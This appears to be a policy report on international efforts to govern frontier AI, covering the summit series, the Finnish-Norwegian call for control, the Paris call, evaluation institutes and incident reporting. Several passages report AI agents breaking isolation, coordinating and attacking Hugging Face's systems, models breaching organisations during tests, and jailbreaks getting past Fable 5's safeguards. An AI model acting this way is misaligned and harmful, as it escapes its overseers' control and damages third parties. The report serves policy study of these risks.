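Britain began the series of AI summits in 2023 with a meeting about the dangers of the most capable models. Later hosts gave more attention to investment, access and economic development.

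| Summit | Official name | Result most relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | A declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign |
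| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | A declaration mainly about access and development, with voluntary cooperation on security |

The change had several causes. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted to speak for countries that fear missing out on AI more than they fear losing control of it. The American government had also changed, and in Paris Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The meetings gave leaders less and less reason to discuss safety, the subject for which Britain had started them, although defenders can say that the later summits involved many more countries and that scientists kept writing the International AI Safety Report.

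Safety returned as a topic in autumn 2026, outside the series. On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gathered governments and companies for a joint call on AI security. Developers promised to report known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models, but the French announcement had no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). At that year's UN General Assembly, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)).

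The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with the International Telecommunication Union's yearly AI for Good conference, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The hosts intend to hold preparatory meetings and to bring together governments, international organisations, companies, universities and campaign groups. Their announcements do not list the governments or companies they will invite.

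Safety is therefore on the agenda, but the wording refers to how people use AI. Some of the worst dangers arise earlier, when a company trains a model or runs it internally, and a summit on safe use could end without anyone discussing them. At the UN Dialogue, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the preparations, named surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats. He was speaking for a coalition of about 40 countries on internet freedom, so this may not be his full view. The Swiss government has also kept the agenda open to new developments, and there have been many since it chose the theme in August 2026.

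The Swiss Federal Council puts the cost of the main event of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit at about 6 million francs, less than one franc per inhabitant, and promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). It had earlier said that hosting would strengthen Switzerland's position as a centre of research and innovation. According to the theory of free riding, this kind of private benefit makes a small state willing to pay.

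### Whether hosts shape what happens

Singapore's research meetings show that a host can influence the result. Singaporean officials helped decide who came, what they discussed and how the conclusions were worded. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing of the 2025 Consensus worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency that regulates AI there. In 2026 the agency had a seat on the steering committee and ran most of the secretariat. That year's companion report was about AI agents, and in January Singapore had published its own guidance on governing them.

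Switzerland had much less influence in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. The two sides had arranged the meeting and agreed on its subjects themselves, and they issued no joint statement afterwards. Six months later, in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have helped prepare that agreement, but there is no sign that Switzerland did more than provide the venue.

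Singapore could shape the text because the participants came as individuals and had no fixed positions to defend. Government delegates bring instructions from home, so the host has most influence before they arrive, when it sets the agenda and circulates the first draft. Switzerland still has that opportunity. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to arrive in Geneva with a common safety agenda and clear red lines for frontier AI, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). For this to work, the Swiss would need to put those red lines on the agenda early and accept the risk that the United States sends a junior official or nobody.

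Qatar and the United Arab Emirates show that a mediator does not need democratic institutions. Qatar hosted the talks that led to the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban, and the Emirates have helped Russia and Ukraine exchange thousands of prisoners. The Emirates will also host the 2028 AI summit, the one after Geneva's (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Both countries are monarchies where most residents are foreigners without political rights, so trust among citizens is unlikely to explain their success. They have money, good relations with rival powers, and rulers who can make a promise quickly and keep it secret. These qualities would be less useful for testing AI models, because other countries need to believe the results, and false results are easier to catch where universities are independent and the press is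 free. The Emirates also build their own models and depend on American chips, so Beijing might doubt their neutrality more on AI than on prisoner exchanges.

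## The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called with 20 other leaders for mandatory tests of frontier models, shared reports of serious incidents and possibly a new international institution. This went further than Singapore and Switzerland, which mostly hosted discussions about AI among others, because it specified what companies and governments should do. The call is not binding, and the United States and China did not join it.

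### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, studied the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026).

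In September, people at the AI companies began to warn the public themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, posted a warning about the pace of development, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it to slow down. Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). Norway would have less power to step in with AI, because the state owns half of the country's largest arms maker but no frontier developer is Norwegian.

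Langsikt, an Oslo think tank that works on long-term policy, had already drawn up ten principles for AI modelled on Norway's oil policy. In 1971 a parliamentary committee had set out ten "oil commandments", the first of which was that Norway must supervise and control all activity on its continental shelf. Foreign oil companies had to accept Norway's terms to drill there. Norway has no such hold over AI developers. It has cheap hydroelectric power, which data centres need, but a developer who finds the conditions too strict can buy power elsewhere. The oil policy is therefore a better guide to how Norway should treat AI at home than to how it could control models trained in California.

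### A call put together by text message

Støre personally recruited some of the signatories. He texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes that Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report. Around that time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron, whose government was asking the UN Security Council to take up the subject. Carney also had his own proposal for a global body on "technological stability". The Norwegian and Finnish text was the first that a large group of leaders could sign.

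The published text names the leaders who signed but not the officials who drafted it. Støre and Stubb, who initiated the call, both had reasons to take it up. As foreign minister in 2006, Støre had started the talks that led to the ban on cluster munitions, so he knew how a small country can build support for a text among other countries. Stubb has an unusually good personal relationship with Donald Trump for a European leader. He said that countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026).

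The call needed only a few officials, two leaders with good contacts and about 250 words of text, so Norwegian and Finnish wealth hardly mattered. Being small may have helped a little, since neither country has a leading AI company whose rivals it might want to hold back. Personal trust between leaders was probably more useful than the trust people within each country have in one another.

### What companies would have to do

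*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.

Only a government can make testing mandatory, but the leaders do not commit to passing such a law. They also leave open who counts as a qualified evaluator and how much access is enough. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model may miss dangerous behaviour that the developer has trained it to suppress. One who can also examine the model's internal workings, see the training records and test a version without safeguards will learn much more, but this access puts more of the company's secrets at risk. The leaders also do not specify what should happen when a model fails a test, so a developer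 could publish an alarming result and release the model the next day without violating the call.

The word "deployment" is a larger problem, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and had not released them. A rule that only set conditions for public release would not have stopped the attack, and more testing without better isolation could create more opportunities for one. To cover such cases, governments would need rules for how companies train models and run them internally. The leaders mention the incidents in their preamble, but none of their three demands directly addresses the stage at which they happened.

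The European Union's AI Act already meets part of this demand by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Eight of the 20 initial signatory countries, including Finland, belong to the EU. For them, the call is mainly a request that the rest of the world adopt similar rules.

### What governments would have to do

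The leaders also ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

Incident reporting is the most practical item in the call and has an encouraging precedent. After Chernobyl in April 1986, governments agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents by September, and it entered into force in October. For AI, governments would have to decide which incidents count as serious, who reports to whom, and how quickly. A model breaking into another company's servers clearly counts. It is harder to decide whether a failed attempt to escape a test environment does, although such near misses might teach other developers the most. Companies will resist reporting if their rivals or prosecutors can read the reports.

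Keeping the promise of access for every region would cost money, and the leaders don't say how much or who would pay. The promise probably made the call more attractive to Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, whose governments also worry about being left out of the benefits of AI.

### An institution and its missing thresholds

Finally, the leaders ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". This wording is cautious, because a government could meet the request to explore by holding a meeting, and the institution could enable verification by publishing methods without inspecting anyone.

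A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need special measures. The leaders do not define one. To do so, they would have to name the ability, such as planning a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon, and agree on a test, a score and who would run the test.

Small choices in test design can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose governments set the threshold at a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a protected network. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten is far below that on a single attempt. But if the tester allows ten independent attempts, the model's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, which is above the threshold. The result also depends on the tools and time the tester provides. A company that wants to avoid the consequences of crossing a threshold will prefer a test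 with fewer attempts, fewer tools and less time.

The consequences of crossing the limits are equally vague. The Norwegian news agency NTB described an institution that could summon states that cross them, and the broadcaster NRK published this summary in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). The English text is weaker. It provides for states to meet after a model crosses a threshold, but it doesn't accuse anyone or require the meeting to decide anything.

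The leaders also did not ask for a pause or a slower pace, as Enikos.gr's *AI* points out. In this respect the governments asked for less than Amodei, whose company they wanted to control. Støre said separately that development must go no faster than people's ability to control it.

### Who signed and who was missing

News reports gave different numbers because some counted signatures as countries. The call had 22 signatures at launch, but they represented only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

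| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, and the European Commission |
| Asia and the Middle East | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Canada |

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Britain and France were missing from the signatories, as were the United States and China. Japan, India, South Korea, Italy and Poland were also missing. Of the ten small rich states compared in this report, Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland and Singapore signed at once, while Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and New Zealand did not. Sweden had held an election eight days earlier, which may explain its absence.

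The list includes rich democracies and two Gulf monarchies, one of which, the United Arab Emirates, builds advanced models of its own. But according to Reporter.gr, the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI that others develop. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the call had many supporters but lacked the critical states.

By 28 October more than 30 states and the Commission had joined the call, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*. France was not a founding signatory, but by November it had cited the call in a declaration of its own.

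### The comparison with the atomic agency

Stubb told Politico that he and Støre would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), within the UN. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN connection. He was alluding to Trump's dislike of the organisation. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's 2027 presidency, would take up the subject, because they are smaller and more focused. The United States belongs to both groups and China to the G20, so this route would put the question to the governments that matter most. But Norway and Finland would lose the initiative, since neither is a member of either group.

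The IAEA checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It relies mainly on accounting: a country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they measure. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 110. It should have 510 left. If inspectors find 500, ten kilograms are missing, which is more than the eight the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But if their measurements are accurate only to within 2 per cent, the whole gap could be measurement error. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and surprise visits, and takes dust samples that can reveal undeclared work.

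The agency cannot force a country to stop, and other governments must decide how to respond to its warnings. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused further inspections, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, years after the inspectors' warning.

Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium by checking whether any is missing, but this does not work for AI models because copying a model leaves the original untouched. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a hand. Inspectors could more easily track the specialised chips and large data centres that developers need to train a frontier model. But a limit based on computing power goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power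 needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years developers need only a ninth of the original amount, and a model that once took a training run above the limit can be matched by one well below it.

The politics are even less similar. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to open, and the agency does not inspect their arsenals. An AI agency built on the same lines would inspect Finland thoroughly and leave alone the leading American and Chinese developers, which it would most need to inspect.

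The IAEA also began with a superpower's proposal, made by President Eisenhower in 1953. It opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its inspection work only after 1970. Ireland's part in that treaty shows that a small state can help prepare such an arrangement, but the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty. For AI, the agency's less famous work may be a more promising precedent than its inspections. It sets safety standards, sends expert missions on request and passes on reports of accidents. None of this would require a country to let inspectors examine its most valuable AI models.

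### Washington's refusal and the talks with Beijing

The United States responded the day after the launch, when Trump told the General Assembly that the country would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said on 23 September that rapid progress was no reason to stop development or to restrict it with new structures of global governance.

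American companies were divided. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei both used their speeches at the UN that day to ask for a global body that sets standards. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a milder American body, to which companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Some officials in the Trump administration liked the idea, but according to Reporter.gr it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk told the president they opposed it. If these three could stop a voluntary scheme at home, they are unlikely to accept a stricter one just because Norway and Finland ask for it.

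Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington three days after the launch. The two governments then agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel resembles one of the call's requests, and Stubb had said that guardrails would serve both countries. But neither government credited the call, and two powers that have experienced or fear the same accidents could have reached the same idea on their own. The dialogue may matter more than anything the call's signatories could agree among themselves, because the United States and China could restrain most of the leading developers. It could also make other countries irrelevant, since neither government is obliged to tell Norway what they discuss.

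### From the October meeting to Paris

The initiative's clearest follow-up was an online meeting that Støre and Stubb convened on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to the Norwegian government, as cited in Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). They discussed how to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks, how every country could trust the safety of frontier models, and how to move towards common principles that all states could accept and developers could apply. Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, joined while her country was dealing with a large, probably AI-assisted cyberattack.

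Støre said afterwards that the participants agreed governments could not ignore the warnings. Experts from interested countries will study ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Romania has offered to share its experience in thematic groups. The experts' work could become the AI equivalent of the seismologists' group in Geneva, which had a monitoring design ready when a nuclear test ban became possible, although that group included Soviet and American scientists from the start.

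On 9 November Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed that day. Ten companies participated: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Libnanews incorrectly counted seven. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the US government, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

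The Paris text goes further than the September call in one respect, because it includes promises from companies. They agreed to support evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control, with non-sensitive results published in a public directory. They did not agree on common limits to risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

Three days later Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent on AI. The British AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, will share methods for testing models and knowledge of their risks. The rest of the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* covers computing, industry and defence. The statement creates no legal obligations. Norway has no frontier developer, so it may gain more from learning from an institute that already tests frontier models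 than from another declaration.

### What the call caused

Without Støre and Stubb's text, neither the October meeting nor the expert work that came out of it would have happened. They probably also contributed to the Paris declaration. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Finnish and Norwegian call among the efforts it built on, and all the countries that signed in Paris except France, five of the six, had been among the call's first signatories. Macron could therefore start with governments that had already agreed to much of the substance.

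He would probably have held a similar meeting anyway. France had asked for the Security Council debate before the call appeared, and it had hosted an AI summit in 2025. The Paris text also names older work, including companies' 2024 promises in Seoul and a G7 discussion at Evian in June 2026. At Evian, European leaders were mainly asking Washington for access to the newest American models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Without Støre and Stubb, a similar declaration might have come a few weeks later, with support from fewer countries.

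There is less reason to credit them with the British agreement, which builds on a 2024 partnership and does not mention the call. Britain's new plan to give AI a prominent place in its G20 presidency matches Støre's wish, but Britain started the series of AI summits and has its own reasons to return to the subject. Singapore, which had signed the call, suggested a UN convention on AI five days after the launch. But the convention would be a different kind of instrument, and Singapore had been working on AI safety for years.

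António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call on the day it appeared and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). He had already described runaway AI as an existential threat on 16 September, so the call did less to change his opinion than to give him a proposal to support.

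### Competing as well as controlling

The same governments also want their companies to use and build more AI. Nordic-Baltic recommendations of 6 November stress competitiveness and adoption, although six of the eight countries in the region had signed the call at its launch. In Finland, 66 per cent of businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 37 per cent in the EU as a whole, according to von der Leyen.

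Before EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin in November, Finland and Estonia sent them a letter asking for an EU response to serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. The two countries also wanted investment in European frontier models, for economic reasons and to give Europe more influence over the technology's future, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Von der Leyen's account of the meeting was mostly about money and included an estimate that "tech sovereignty" would cost at least €500 billion. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

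Wanting hospitals to use AI is consistent with wanting strict tests for the few models that could cause a catastrophe. Building European frontier models is harder to reconcile with the call for control. It would give Europeans a developer they could regulate directly, and perhaps a seat in talks between the leading powers. But it would add a competitor to a race that Støre says must not outrun human control, and it would give European governments a company of their own to protect. The Nordic countries found it easier to oppose CFCs because they had no CFC producers of their own.

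### Critics and replies

Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, thinks the call has no real power, and many Norwegian experts would agree. He told Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, that a signature from Støre does not determine what an American company develops. He would also like Europe to innovate more instead of mainly regulating. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, thinks the leaders have promised to want rules but have not written any. He noted that there is no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions.

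Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less conceded the point when NRK asked him what a call changes, answering that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic tool available when a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. Støre accepts that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China. These replies justify making the attempt, since it required almost nothing of the governments, but they do not explain how it would bring in those two countries.

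Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, thinks the leaders chose the wrong approach. He argues that they are losing control over companies, not over a technology. A global agreement will take years, while European law and ordinary laws against hacking already allow governments to act. He expects the recklessness would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

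This is the most useful criticism, because several signatories could act on it by themselves. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act without waiting for the United States, and a European prosecutor can investigate a break-in on European servers. Enforcement would also reach companies that ignored the call, including Google and Meta, which both do a lot of business in Europe. But the AI Act applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, and much of the danger arises earlier, during training and internal tests in the United States. The Trump administration might also respond to large fines with tariffs, a risk Norway has already had to consider in managing its oil fund.

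Enforcement can support diplomacy, because a government that fines a company for hiding an incident gives others a reason to agree on how to report one. So far the call has worked best with those who already favored common rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for them before they signed in Paris, while the companies and governments most opposed have not changed their position.

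## What leadership on AI risk would take now

The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI gave companies and governments that dislike common rules no new reason to accept them. Several 2026 proposals try to provide one. Most are for "middle powers", states below the great powers with enough economic or diplomatic weight to matter in coalitions. The term covers India and Brazil as well as Norway, so a plan for middle powers may be of little use to a country of five to ten million people acting alone.

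The table compares five proposals. The costs are rough estimates of yearly public spending by one small country.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | Cost to a small state | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests as a condition of selling in a pooled market | The EU or several other large importers | A few million dollars, plus any American tariffs | Release the model there later or not at all |
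| A shared evaluation institute | Partner governments, and developers who supply models | $10–90 million | Withhold a model or allow only shallow tests |
| Common incident reporting | The governments that share reports | $2–5 million | Call an incident minor or keep it secret |
| Conditions on data centres | The operator and, for American chips, Washington | Lost investment | Build in another country |
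| Laws for others to copy | The national parliament, within EU law where it applies | A few million dollars | Do no business there |

### Access to a pooled market

According to PYMNTS, LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies test models before deployment and accept independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU, which together produce about 29 per cent of world output, slightly more than the United States. Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) made a similar case in February and included Finland and Singapore among the countries that together have enough weight to enforce standards.

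A hypothetical example shows why these states would have to act together. Suppose a developer makes $50 billion a year in profit, spread across countries in proportion to GDP, and delaying a model worldwide for a month of tests would cost it $1 billion. The company makes $200 million a year in Norway, so it would rather leave Norway than delay everywhere. It makes $14.5 billion a year in the pooled market, so it would rather accept the tests than leave.

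But the company could release the model elsewhere at once and make only the pooled market wait. Google opened its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. The regulator had influence over an American company because EU law made it responsible for supervising Google. Users elsewhere still had the chatbot two months earlier, and a dangerous model could do its damage in that time.

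Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, is sceptical of the whole approach. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he accepts that such laws formally cover only entry to a market, but he thinks companies can't feasibly develop wholly separate AI products for a single market. If so, a European test could also change the model that Americans use. LaForge and Orr would welcome this, but Washington would probably see it as foreign regulation of American companies.

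The coalition would also be hard to hold together. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) warns that these countries have different interests and values, and that both superpowers may try to obstruct them. Finland has about 1.2 per cent of the EU's population but votes on EU law, while Norway adopts most EU single-market rules without a vote. For either country, persuading the EU to enforce the AI Act firmly is more realistic than assembling a new bloc that includes India.

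### Incident reports and data centres

Incident reporting needs fewer allies, because two governments can start exchanging reports as soon as they agree on a form. Developers may hide incidents, but governments can also collect reports from the victims. EU cybersecurity law already requires important companies in sectors such as energy and health to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. If Finland added a question to these reports about whether an AI agent was involved, it would learn of some incidents without the developer's help. Britain is considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Such a law could cover Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

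Reports are easier to compare if everyone grades incidents in the same way. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to grade jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A small state could adopt the scale for almost nothing, but it would then be judging the companies by a standard they wrote.

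A state that hosts data centres could regulate training itself, which rules about sales mostly miss. It could require operators to report large training runs, admit inspectors and keep a way to shut a run down. Norway's cheap electricity helps it attract data centres, and in September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay about $6.2 billion over five years for computing capacity in Narvik. But if such conditions drove away a contract of that size, Norway would lose business worth about 0.24 per cent of its GDP each year, and the company could train the same model in Texas.

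The United States has set its own conditions on exports of advanced chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes a rule of November 2026 that requires exporters anywhere to get a licence if a data centre will give companies based in China and other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that exporters also need licences for all customers in Singapore and four other countries where American officials see a high risk of diversion.

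A country that hosts data centers could ask their operators for similar records about customers and check those records for signs of dangerous training runs. But Norway can enforce its terms only within its borders, because it lacks the United States' power to refuse licenses for the chips worldwide.

### Laws and public purchasing

Singapore, Switzerland and New Zealand are freer to experiment with AI laws than EU members, which must follow the common rules in the AI Act. But in most small states, a law on training frontier models would apply to nobody. Experiments are more useful in areas the state itself controls, such as what its ministries, hospitals and power grids buy.

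Public bodies in the EU buy roughly €2 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13.6 per cent of its GDP, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). If Norway's public bodies spend the same share, they spend about $70 billion a year. A law could require them to buy AI only from companies that accept independent tests, report incidents and provide a way to switch the system off. Brookings recommends binding purchase commitments to give European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers enough customers to grow, and those contracts could also include safety terms. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but terms that apply equally to every supplier should be easier to defend.

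A company that refused would lose little more than some Norwegian sales, so most of the benefit would depend on larger buyers copying the policy.

### What an evaluation institute would cost

The UK AI Security Institute is the best guide to the cost of testing frontier models. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million (about $89 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is nearly $900,000 per technical employee, though the budget also covers support staff, research grants and some computing. The institute can also use national supercomputers, so its budget understates the full cost.

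| Size of institute | Cost per year | Share of Norway's GDP | Share of Finland's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 technical staff, as in Britain | $89 million | 0.017% | 0.029% |
| About 33 technical staff | $30 million | 0.006% | 0.010% |
| About 13 technical staff | $12 million | 0.002% | 0.004% |

An institute with 13 technical staff would cost Norway about the same share of GDP as Britain spends on its own. Either country could afford even the largest version.

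Neither Norway nor Finland appears to have a separate budget for testing frontier models. In 2023 Norway promised at least a billion kroner for AI research over five years, or about $21 million a year across all AI topics. A testing institute the size of Britain's would cost about four times as much. Finland has set aside about €250 million for a new AI supercomputer, enough to run such an institute for more than three years. Both governments are already committing sums of this order to AI, but mostly to develop and use it.

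The five Nordic countries could together fund an institute the size of Britain's for about $3 per inhabitant a year. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers can gain influence through partnerships in which each contributes a different strength. Finland could offer computing, Norway money, and Singapore its experience of testing models in many languages. Private funding is much smaller. Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million in 2026, through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for projects on how these countries could make AI safer, for example as independent evaluators or neutral monitors of an agreement.

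### What money does not buy

The British institute, like Singapore's, cannot force a company to hand over an unreleased model and relies largely on voluntary agreements. It was one of the outside groups that tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic has since promised to give the US government expanded early access to some of its most capable models and to provide staff to work alongside the government's evaluators. A new institute in Oslo would have to earn such access by finding problems that Anthropic and its existing testers had missed.

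Finland could also get access to models through the AI Act, which allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A good Finnish institute could supply those experts. This gives Finland an advantage over richer Norway, although the Commission would normally use the power for models already on the European market.

Hiring specialists may be harder than finding the money for an institute. The British institute has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, while leading AI companies often pay several times that. Many of the people best able to find dangerous abilities in a model could also get jobs building one. Some will accept lower pay to work on safety or to move home, but an institute with 13 technical staff could still lose most of its knowledge of biological risks if two people resigned. A joint institute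 would be less vulnerable to resignations, but the Nordic governments would have to agree on which city would host it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Critics think these plans underestimate how much small states depend on the United States. Their best evidence is from June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

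The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only weaknesses that less capable models could also find, but the company had an obvious interest in resuming sales. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations, including federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, but foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

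OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers that month. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says the government barred a public release, but *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) describes the government's action as a request.

The order's wording covered British and Norwegian testers as much as anyone else, so Washington could cut off a foreign evaluation institute even when the developer wants to cooperate.

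### Four futures for dependent countries

Phillips-Robins and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment think a country's best strategy depends on how fast the most capable models improve and how far ahead they are of cheap or open ones. They use these two variables to define four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large gap. A few American companies have systems that nobody can easily copy, and the government restricts access to these systems because they are useful for war and cyberattacks. Allies may lobby for access, mainly for their government agencies, but the public gets much less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise countries to find a place in the AI supply chain that the United States cannot do without, and consider such leverage valuable in almost every future. Few small states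 have this leverage. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication is the main maker of the machines that write patterns for the most advanced chips, but Intel owns most of it.

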